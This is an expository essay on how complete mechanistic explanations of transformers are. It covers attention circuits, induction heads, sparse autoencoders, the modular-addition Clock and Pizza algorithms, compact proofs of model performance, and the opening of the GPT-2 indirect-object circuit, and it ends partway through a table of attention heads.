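# How complete mechanistic explanations of transformers are: attention, the residual stream and interactions between components

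## The parts of a transformer and what a complete account would cover

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does by working out the computation inside it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compared this to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code. Most of the work since then concerns transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models. The explanations tend to be partial, and a typical one names a few components that matter for some behaviour and describes what each does. Readers can easily conclude that little else is going on. Whether they are right depends on what else a transformer contains and how its parts affect one another.

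### The residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. It takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. At each token position it keeps a vector called the residual stream. This vector starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers the model learned for that vocabulary entry, and each layer adds to it. Attention layers carry information from some positions to others. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers alternate with them and work on each position separately. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

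Layers only ever add. The final vector at position $i$ is therefore a plain sum,

$$x_i^{\text{final}} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{h} h(x)_i + \sum_{m} m(x)_i ,$$

with one term for the embedding, one for each attention head $h$ (the unit inside an attention layer) and one for each MLP layer $m$. Because unembedding is a matrix multiplication, the logits split up in the same way. That lets researchers read off how much each component contributes directly to the score of a given token, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out. (The formula ignores layer normalization, a rescaling of the vector before each layer reads it. Elhage and colleagues fold most of that operation into the neighbouring weights, which leaves a scale factor that varies with the input.)

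Because the residual stream is a sum, it is easy to partly explain an answer by finding the large terms that favour it and describing them. But even an accurate list of these terms does not explain where they came from, because each term depends on the sum up to that point. A head in layer 7, for example, computes its output from the residual stream after layer 6, which includes the outputs of all the earlier layers.

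The stream is also crowded. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, Elhage and colleagues point out, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to one, and about as many neurons have yet to read from it. They saw hints that some neurons and heads clear space by writing the negative of what they read. Nor can anyone read the stream one coordinate at a time. One could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that touches it, and the model would behave exactly as before, so in theory its 17th coordinate has no reason to mean anything in particular. (In practice some coordinates do stand out. A 2023 paper in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* provisionally blames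 the Adam optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.)

An MLP layer computes

$$m(x)_i = W_{\text{out}}\; g(W_{\text{in}}\, x_i),$$

where $g$ is a non-linear function that acts on each neuron separately. Each row of $W_{\text{in}}$ works as a pattern detector, and the matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is what the layer adds to the stream, in proportion to how strongly that neuron fires. The non-linearity blocks the algebra that makes attention heads tractable. Elhage and colleagues had so little success with MLP layers that they studied toy models without them, which they called a major weakness of their work: MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

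### Inside an attention head

An attention layer has several heads, which run in parallel and add their outputs to the stream independently. Four matrices of learned weights determine which positions a head takes information from and what it takes from them, and therefore what it adds to the stream. The query, key and value matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ each map a stream vector to a much shorter one of length $d_{\text{head}}$, and the output matrix $W_O$ maps back up to the full width of the stream.

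Take a destination position $i$ and a source position $j$ that is no later than $i$. The head's attention score for the pair is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \frac{x_i^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K .$$

This is a bilinear form: hold either vector fixed and the score is linear in the other. So if $x_i$ is a sum of five contributions from earlier components and $x_j$ a sum of six, the score is a sum of thirty terms, one for each pairing. A softmax over the source positions then gives the attention weights,

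$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}},$$

which are positive and add up to one. Positions compete, in other words, and a high score at $j$ counts for little if some other position scores higher still. The head's output is the weighted sum

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V .$$

Researchers call $W_{QK}$ the head's QK circuit, which determines where it attends, and $W_{OV}$ its OV circuit, which determines what it copies from there.

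The QK and OV matrices are each a product of two smaller matrices, and a product cannot have a higher rank than its narrowest factor. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues typically had 12 heads per layer and a head dimension of 64, hence a stream of 768 dimensions. $W_{QK}$ is then a 768-by-768 matrix with a rank of at most 64. The query and key sides each ignore at least 704 dimensions of the stream. The OV circuit can read from at most 64 dimensions and write to at most 64. This is why many heads can share one stream without interfering with each other, and why a later head picks up an earlier head's output only where the subspace it reads from overlaps the one the earlier head writes to.

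The two circuits can be separated, as Elhage and colleagues show with a thought experiment. They imagine running an attention-only model once to record every head's attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns held fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. The hard part of explaining such a model is therefore explaining its attention patterns, and an account that takes them as given leaves this out even if it is exact about everything else.

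In a model with a single attention layer, the attention patterns depend only on the tokens and their positions, so the model can be written out as lookup tables. Each head raises or lowers the probability of triples of the form source … destination, next token. The tables also explain some of the model's mistakes. Suppose one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit relates "keep" to "in" and "at", and its OV circuit relates "keep" to "mind" and "bay", but neither circuit relates the destination to the output. The head must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such bugs.

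### Composition and the induction head

In a transformer with two or more attention layers, a head can read what an earlier head wrote, which is called composition. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) defines three kinds, according to which of the later head's matrices reads the earlier output. In Q-composition, the query matrix reads it, which changes what the later head attends to. In K-composition, the key matrix reads it, which changes how a source position matches incoming queries. In V-composition, the value matrix reads it, which changes the information the later head moves. Two V-composed heads behave like one extra head, a "virtual attention head", whose attention pattern and OV matrix are the products of the originals. Q- and K-composition have no equally simple form because they act before the softmax.

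The standard example is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models. Suppose the tokenizer splits the name "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the name has appeared once in a text whose latest token is a second "D". In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it, so at the first "urs" it adds a vector to the residual stream that encodes "the previous token was D". In the second layer, the induction head forms its query at the second "D" from the current token. Its keys include the previous-token head's output, and its QK circuit gives a position a high score when the token before that position matches the current token. The best match is the first "urs", and the OV circuit copies that token, which raises the logit of "urs" as the next token.

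An induction head's attention pattern is useful because it shows that the head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, but it doesn't show how the head finds that token. The head relies on a previous-token head a layer earlier, whose own pattern looks trivial, to copy information about each token to the next position.

The evidence for this mechanism in small models is good. The heads work on repeated sequences of random tokens, where the statistics of English can't help, and the products of weight matrices have the properties that matching and copying require. But the first account of how the heads connect was incomplete. Elhage and colleagues measured composition between two heads by the size of the product of their matrices, relative to the sizes of the individual matrices, and later found a bug in the code behind their diagram. The corrected diagram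 showed more composition than they had reported, with two of the induction heads also relying on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

Different connections between heads can produce the same behaviour. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a version that uses Q-composition. An earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and writes the position of that occurrence into the residual stream. The induction head then uses this position as its query. This works only in models that store positions in the residual stream, and many models do not.

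Researchers usually identify induction heads in large models by their behaviour. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) call a head an induction head if, on a repeated random sequence, it attends to the token that followed the last occurrence of the current token and raises the logit of the token it attends to. They chose this behavioural definition because weights are much harder to analyse once a model has MLP layers. They studied 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads, and they argue that induction heads drive much of in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it sees more of a text. They call their evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models, but it is mostly correlational for large models.

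Labeling a head in a large model an "induction head" usually doesn't establish which earlier heads it reads from. For example, *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) classified the 192 heads of a model whose keys and values all derive from one compressed vector per position. It found previous-token heads in layers 1 to 5 and five induction heads, all in layer 12. That ordering fits the two-step mechanism, but the scores measure only where heads attend, not what one head reads from another.

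Tracing how attention heads compose would be a large job, because there are far more possible interactions than heads. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model often used in this research, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads. Two layers can be chosen in 66 ways, and one head from each in 144 ways, which gives 9,504 pairs. Each pair can compose in three ways, so there are 28,512 possible links. There are also 380,160 chains of three heads in different layers, and these counts exclude the MLP layers. Most of the links are probably negligible. In their two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found that most heads took part in no substantial composition and that virtual attention heads had little effect on performance. Researchers would still have to check the links, and larger models may differ.

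Heads can also work together without composing. Adhikari trained tiny models on sequences that contain two names and then repeat one of them; the model had to output the name that does not recur. A model with one head assigned each name a probability of about one half. A model with two heads in the same layer, where neither can read the other's output, was perfectly accurate. One head's output pointed roughly along the sum of the two name directions (correct plus incorrect) and the other's along their difference (correct minus incorrect), though Adhikari notes that the split is not perfectly clean. Adding the two outputs roughly cancels the incorrect name, so neither head's contribution makes sense without the other's.

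### Features, and the tools for finding them

Researchers can interpret the weights at a model's input and output in terms of tokens. In the middle layers they need another unit of description, and the usual candidate is the feature. A feature is a direction or learned unit in the model's activations that stands for a property a person can interpret, such as "this text is in French". Superposition is the hypothesis that models represent more features than they have neurons or dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which causes some interference. This would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things.

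A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition. Researchers train it to rebuild an activation vector $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_k f_k(x)\, d_k ,$$

where the $d_k$ are directions from a large dictionary, $b$ is a constant and only a few of the strengths $f_k(x)$ differ from zero on any one input. A transcoder has the same sparse form but learns to produce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so it can stand in for the layer. *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, uses a cross-layer transcoder, which also writes to later layers, in place of all the MLP layers of a model. The result is a replacement model, a copy with sparse and more interpretable parts.

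*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation that plays a significant role in some task. Researchers find circuits by ablating or patching components. Ablation removes a component's output, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average, and patching replaces it with the component's output on a different input. If the model's answer changes, the component mattered, at least with everything else left in place.

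In July 2025 Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2021 framework, revisited it with these tools in mind. His note is a proposal and reports no new experiment. It appeared in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), whose contents are meant to be treated like remarks at a lab meeting. Olah starts from a feature X, which detects some property, and derives two others from it: prev(X), active when X was present at the previous token, and say(X), which pushes the model towards an output that would trigger X. In these terms, a copying head's OV circuit turns X into say(X), and a previous-token head's OV circuit turns X into prev(X). An induction head has the OV circuit of a copying head, and its QK circuit matches X at the query position with prev(X) at the key position. The QK circuit may also match prev(Y) at the query with "Y was two tokens back" at the key, which would let the head line up longer stretches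 of text.

The restatement also explains why the original test for copying worked. In 2021 the team could not extract features from superposition, so it tested for copying indirectly, by checking whether a head's OV circuit, multiplied out from token embeddings to logits, had mostly positive eigenvalues. Olah explains that token embeddings are roughly the simple features of the earliest layers, and the unembedding directions are roughly their say(X) counterparts, so a head that turns each X into its own say(X) gives a matrix that is close to diagonal, with positive entries. The test relies on treating tokens as features, which is a fair approximation in a model with one or two layers but a poor one deep inside a large model.

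### What "complete" can range over

A claim that an explanation is complete should specify the range of inputs it covers. The narrowest range is a single prompt, which is what *Circuit Tracing* aims to explain. For each prompt of interest, it draws an attribution graph of how active features in an 18-layer model influenced one another and the output. A completeness score measures how much of the graph rests on unexplained parts. A perfect graph would account for everything that led to one answer, but it might not apply to other prompts.

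A wider explanation covers one behaviour, such as continuing a repeated sequence, on all the prompts that call for it. Researchers first check whether a circuit is faithful, meaning that it reproduces the behaviour when it runs without the rest of the model. A stricter requirement is that the circuit be complete, meaning that it contains every component that contributes, including those that act only when others are missing. There is a formal test for completeness. A faithful circuit can be incomplete, because half of a redundant mechanism may be enough to produce the right answer.

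One can instead try to explain what a single component does on all inputs. The literal copying that defines an induction head is only part of such an account. Olsson and colleagues saw some of the same heads take part in more abstract kinds of pattern completion. An explanation of sequence copying could therefore cover that behaviour completely and still leave unexplained much of what the heads involved do on ordinary text.

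The widest range an account can cover is the whole model, meaning every component on every input. Olsson and colleagues describe the 2021 work by Elhage and colleagues as "a near-complete account" of how one- and two-layer attention-only models function. But even for a one-layer model, covering everything is different from understanding it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the expanded OV table of a single head has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their grasp of the one-layer model to understanding a large database, because no algorithmic mystery remains but there is far too much for anyone to hold in their head.

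No comparable account exists for a large model. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) finds that research so far has analyzed toy models or small fragments of larger ones, and that the field has no accepted metric for completeness. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers need explicit principles of inference to combine local findings into cumulative knowledge of a model's mechanisms, and they propose five.

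### What partial accounts leave out

Partial accounts tend to have the same gaps: why heads attend where they do, what the residual stream holds, and how components interact.

An attention pattern shows where a head attends but not why. The reasons are easy to skip because the pattern is easy to plot, a description such as "This head attends from the second D to urs" looks like an explanation, and holding the patterns fixed makes the remaining algebra much simpler. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic extended their attribution graphs to explain attention patterns through interactions between features, which they described as filling "a major missing piece" in their method. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (ICML 2026) also treats explaining why each head attends where it does as a crucial part of finding circuits.

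An SAE or transcoder never reproduces its target exactly. Researchers can label the features they find, but the remainder stays unlabeled, and later layers of the original model still read it from the residual stream. A label also usually records only which texts activate a feature. The feature's effect depends on which later heads and neurons read its direction, and this has to be determined separately because many components write to and read from the stream.

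Researchers miss interactions mainly because they so often test components one at a time. Elhage and colleagues noticed that one head's weight for a token may be zero because another head already attends to that token and does the same job. Removing one of two interchangeable heads may hardly change the output, which makes both look unimportant. A behaviour may even be spread over several heads, none of which shows it alone, a hypothesis called attention superposition. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues more broadly that obvious units such as neurons and attention heads often don't correspond to functional roles. Testing groups of heads would catch more of this, but GPT-2 small's 144 heads form $2^{144}$ possible subsets, about $2 \times 10^{43}$, so researchers need a good guess about which ones to try.

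## Modular addition in a one-layer transformer

The transformer that researchers have come closest to explaining completely has one layer and adds two numbers modulo 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues set out to reverse engineer all of it in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The model has only 12,769 possible inputs, so they could check their claims on every one. They explained little about how the MLP layer contributes, however, and similar networks turned out to add in a different way. The field came to treat the task as solved, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still calls the algorithm "fully reverse-engineered".

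### The task and the algorithm

The model reads three tokens: $a$, $b$ and an equals sign, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers from 0 to 112. At the equals sign it has to output the remainder of $a+b$ after division by 113, so 50 and 80 give 17. It has four attention heads, a residual stream of 128 dimensions, 512 MLP neurons and no layer normalization. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the pairs. It soon memorized these but did badly on unseen pairs until around epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them climbed to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

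Adding on a clock face works the same way. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because the hand turns through the two angles in succession. The model places its 113 numbers around a circle, and it uses several circles at once. On the circle with frequency $k$, each step from one number to the next turns the hand by an angle $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The algorithm then has four steps:

1. The embedding turns $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and does the same for $b$.
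2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle. If $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ are the two angles, then $\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$, and a matching identity gives the sine.
3. For every candidate answer $c$, the output weights compute $\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$. Here $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are fixed numbers, so a matrix multiplication is enough.
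4. The model adds up the results for its different frequencies, and the total is the logit of $c$.

The cosine in step 3 equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer and is smaller for every other $c$, but with only one frequency the margin is tiny. The model uses five frequencies, $k = 14$, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With $k = 14$ alone, the right answer to 50 + 80 scores 1. The answer 25 is too high by 8, and eight steps turn the hand by 112/113 of a full circle, almost back to where it started, so 25 scores $\cos(2\pi/113)$, or about 0.998.

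Choosing another frequency doesn't remove the problem because 113 is prime, so every frequency puts some wrong answer 1/113 of a turn from the right one. At $k=1$ that answer is the next number, but it differs from one frequency to another. With $k=35$, the answer 25 lands nearly opposite the right one and scores −0.990. If all five frequencies count equally, 25 gets a total of about 1.4 and the right answer gets 5.

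### Why the heads attend where they do

Step 2 requires multiplying terms that depend on $a$ by terms that depend on $b$. Part of this multiplication happens in the attention patterns, which Nanda and colleagues explained from the weights.

From the equals sign, each head puts nearly all its attention on $a$ and $b$, with only 0.1% to 0.4% left for the equals sign itself. The equals sign never changes, so neither does the query, and a head's score for a number is simply an entry in a table of 113 values. For each head, that table traces a wave of a single frequency, which accounts for 92% to 99% of its variance. A softmax over two options depends only on the difference between their scores, and over the range the model uses, it is close to a straight line. (Replacing it with an actual straight line slightly improved the model.) A head's attention to $a$ is therefore roughly

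$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \gamma\,\big[\cos(w_k(a+\theta)) - \cos(w_k(b+\theta))\big],$$

for some constants $\gamma$ and $\theta$. The head multiplies this weight by what its OV circuit copies, which is also made of sines and cosines, and the result contains the products that step 2 requires. So these heads use attention to multiply, where an induction head uses it to find a particular token.

Two of the four heads work like this, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two look odd individually, because their attention follows frequency 42 but their OV circuits carry all five frequencies. They make sense as a pair because their OV circuits are nearly identical, and whenever one attends more to $a$, the other attends more to $b$ by the same amount. The products therefore cancel, and the pair adds a copy of both inputs to the residual stream. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay, a training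 penalty on large weights, keeps the embeddings small, and that the model uses these two heads to enlarge them. By elimination, the products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must come mostly from the MLP layer.

### The evidence

The weights have the structure that the algorithm requires. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, approximate the neuron-to-logit matrix to within 0.55% of its norm. Along those directions, $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ explain 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activations. A weighted sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the model's 1.4 million logits.

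Nanda and colleagues then tested the account by ablation. In some tests, they used a Fourier transform to decompose the logits into waves over $a$ and $b$, deleted some of the waves and measured the loss on the answers. Deleting any of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while deleting any other frequency did not raise it. The table gives the results of their broader replacements. A model that guesses uniformly would have a loss of about 4.7.

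| Change to the model | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple one-frequency formulas | $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the key-frequency waves in the logits | $7.2 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Four more training runs settled on other frequencies, three or four each, and passed the same kind of test.

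This is very strong evidence that the model computes its answers using the five frequencies. The improvements also mean that the account describes a slightly cleaner model than the one the researchers trained. No single-frequency formula fits the remaining 79 neurons well, and the researchers describe 5% of the logit variance only by noting that the model performs better without it. Calling this noise is reasonable here because they could check every input. In a language model, an unexplained portion of that size could include behaviour that appears only on inputs nobody has tried.

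Nanda and colleagues also used this account to study training. They tracked how well the model did with only the key frequencies, and how well it did on its training data without them. The addition circuit formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while the loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. Performance on those pairs improved suddenly afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorized answers.

### A second algorithm

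In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. Their standard one-layer transformer used the algorithm above, which they call the Clock. In another network, they fixed the attention so that both inputs always got the same weight, so the network could not use attention to multiply. This network learned the same circular embeddings and still added perfectly.

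This network averages the two points on the circle. The midpoint is

$$\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, as if finding a slice of pizza. That takes an absolute value, which is easy to build from ReLU neurons (a ReLU outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise). The logit for $c$ comes out as

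$$\big|\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\big)\big|\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The first factor in the Pizza formula, which the Clock lacks, is a weakness. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish their different sums. The network gets around this by using several circles. It got 32.8% of the answers right with one circle and 91.4% with three. On individual circles, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%.

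These networks both have circles in their embeddings, so the embeddings alone would not have distinguished them. They differ in how the logits depend on $a-b$, and in whether changing $a$ affects a logit in the same way as changing $b$. When Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the learned attention a network kept, they saw a sharp switch from Pizza to Clock as the share rose. Wider networks switched at a larger share.

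Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained met their criterion for circular embeddings, and for those with two to four layers the figure was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. So the Clock is still a good account of the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, but not of how transformers in general learn to add.

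Whether Clock and Pizza are two algorithms also depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network carry out the same, more abstract procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders under several smaller divisors. Even if that is right, predicting which inputs give a weak answer still requires knowing whether a network uses Clock or Pizza.

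The choice of basis also affects how complicated a network's algorithm looks. Every nonzero number modulo 113 is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents. *The Discrete-Log Clock* finds that when the numbers are ordered by exponent, networks that multiply modulo 113 have only a few frequencies in their embedding, as in modular addition, and their neurons cluster by frequency. Without this reordering, the networks had seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a much messier algorithm.

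### What the MLP layer computes

Both 2023 papers described the MLP layer's inputs and outputs and checked these descriptions by running the network on every possible input, but neither explained how the neurons compute the outputs from the inputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained this for networks with fixed attention that add modulo 59.

In these networks, the MLP layer receives the midpoint, which carries half the angle of the sum, and has to double that angle. Nearly every neuron responds mainly to one frequency and writes to the logits at the same frequency. Each neuron also has a phase $\phi_i$, the angle to which it responds most strongly, up to a sign. Yip and colleagues noticed that the phase with which a neuron writes to the logits is almost exactly twice the phase with which it reads, and that the phases are spread roughly evenly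 around the circle. Adding up many such neurons approximates an integral with a known value:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\big[\cos(\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}+\phi)\big]\cos(w_k c+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

Each neuron contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under the curve. The neuron's phase and the inputs set the rectangle's height, and the neuron's weights set its width. The rectangles' total area came within 3% to 5% of the true integral, depending on the frequency.

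This also revealed a mistake about which parts matter. In a Pizza network, the Clock formula fit the logits better ($R^2$ of 0.98) than the Pizza formula did (0.86), although the Pizza formula should fit best. The cause was each neuron's second-strongest frequency, which is almost always twice its main one. Its contribution is proportional to $-\cos(w_k(a-b))\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which favours the right answer when $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle, where the Pizza formula fails. Zhong and colleagues had seen circles with this doubling and judged them unimportant to the final predictions, partly because those circles alone got only 16.7% of answers right. Testing the circles alone missed their importance because they mainly correct the errors of other circles.

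The explanation doesn't fit every network. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron wrote at the same frequency it read. The phase doubling was clear at every frequency in 78 of those 100. Attention in the original modulo-113 model varies with the input, so Yip and colleagues did not show that its MLP layer works this way.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

The strictest way to check that an explanation isn't missing anything else is to use it to prove that the model performs well, as Gross, Agrawal and colleagues do in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Running a model on every input always proves its accuracy, but this takes a lot of computation and no understanding. An explanation should allow a shorter proof. Where the explanation has a gap, the proof must either assume the worst case, which lowers the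 accuracy it can guarantee, or check cases individually, which makes it longer. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that this method can grade any mechanistic explanation, however researchers arrived at it.

Gross and colleagues tried this on an even simpler model, with one attention head and no MLP layer, that takes four numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. They trained 151 copies, which averaged 99.92% accuracy. Their explanation is that the head attends far more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Adding 1 to a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, and the number at the query position makes hardly any difference.

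Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from the model's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. Proof length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the program. The researchers wrote 102 such proof strategies, four of which are shown in the table. The last column gives an estimate of how many free parameters in the explanation must be determined by observation.

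| Strategy | Accuracy it guarantees | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | $2^{47}$ | $2^{30}$ |
| Check only inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ | $2^{14}$ |
| Also use the finding that attention depends on size | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| The same, with simplified attention scores and direct path | 61.0% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |

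The second strategy works because the model has separate paths for attention scores, for copying and for the direct route around the head. Gross and colleagues showed that, for this kind of model, correct answers on certain simple inputs guarantee correct answers on the mixed ones. That alone cuts the work by a factor of about four million. The third strategy cuts it by another factor of 16 but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 percentage points.

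Better understanding raised the guarantee for a proof of fixed length. When a proof bounds two parts of a sum separately, it may assume two worst cases that can't happen together. The proofs avoided much of this by using the fact that one part barely varies along some axis. Without that step, the third strategy guarantees only 34.9%. Guarantees also tended to be tighter for models whose attention scores were closer to the idealized pattern, although the relationship was loose.

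Most people would probably accept the one-sentence explanation of this model as complete, so the missing 30 points need explaining. Part of the gap comes from real ignorance. Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part of the proof about copying, apparently because they did not know how the head's narrow matrices copy 64 different numbers. Another part comes from what they call compounding structureless noise. When a proof simplifies several matrices, each error is small, but unless we know how the errors combine, the bound has to allow for them reinforcing one another. The bound soon becomes worthless, although the errors mostly don't add up in the actual model. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short reason for this that a human could understand.

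A loose bound is hard to interpret as a measure of understanding, because it may result from a gap in the explanation or only from requiring the bound to hold in the worst case. Gross and colleagues suggest that later work might settle for guarantees about typical behaviour.

Yip and colleagues had the same difficulty when they applied the method to their MLP layer. They proved, without running the model on every input, that the relative error of the numerical integration is at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. A bound under 100% shows that the explanation carries some information, but this one is much looser than the measured error of 3% to 5%. The errors partly cancel where rectangles crowd together on one stretch of the curve and leave gaps on the next, but the team found no efficient way to prove by how much.

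### Formal work from 2026

Researchers often study larger models through a sparse substitute, such as an SAE or a transcoder, so a formal guarantee has to cover the difference between the substitute and the model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, compute such guarantees one layer at a time, mainly for GPT-2. They construct a continuous region containing the activations for a sentence and its paraphrases, then use verification software to bound the substitute's largest error in that region. The certified error grows in later layers, but so does the largest error they found by deliberate search, so loose proofs aren't the only reason for the growth.

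Retraining one SAE with the verifier in mind cut its certified error by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 most active features could be guaranteed to survive a paraphrase. Some of that instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next token for 21% of paraphrases that replaced a single word with a synonym. The guarantees for individual layers can't yet be combined into one for the whole model.

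Ladner and Althoff add that a faithful substitute may still be incomplete, because it may lack a feature for something unsafe that the model represents. Their guarantees also don't cover attention. They consider attention layers easier to interpret because one can see which tokens each token attends to, but that shows only where attention moves information from and to. Their results don't settle how long a full explanation of a language model would have to be, or whether one is possible.

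Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues define a full explanation in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026). They split a model into components and the connections between them. An interpretation is complete if every component has an explanation that people can understand. It is faithful if someone could rebuild each component's function from its explanation, to within a chosen tolerance. They prefer the shortest interpretation that meets this tolerance, and they derive a condition under which compressing the decomposition guarantees a more concise explanation.

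On this definition, completeness depends on how one divides the model. The 2023 account could be complete if one treats the addition network's MLP layer as a single component, since a description of the layer's outputs might then be enough. It is incomplete if each of the 512 neurons counts separately, because 79 of them had no good description.

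## Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The addition networks did only one task, so explaining how they did it explained the whole network. A language model does many tasks, and researchers usually try to explain one at a time. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit of this kind, which GPT-2 small uses to complete prompts with two names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI.

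Wang and colleagues made their prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and used both orders of the two names. They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the repeated one. The correct name had the higher logit on 99.3% of the prompts.

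Three steps are enough to solve the task: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. Wang and colleagues attribute these steps to 26 of the model's 144 heads, which they sort into seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Class | Heads | Main attention | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | From "went" to the first "John" | Record at "went" that "John" came just before |
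| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that "John" is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | From the second "John" to "went" | Produce the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | From the final "to" to the second "John" | Bring the signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John" |
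| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | From "to" to "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | From "to" to "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
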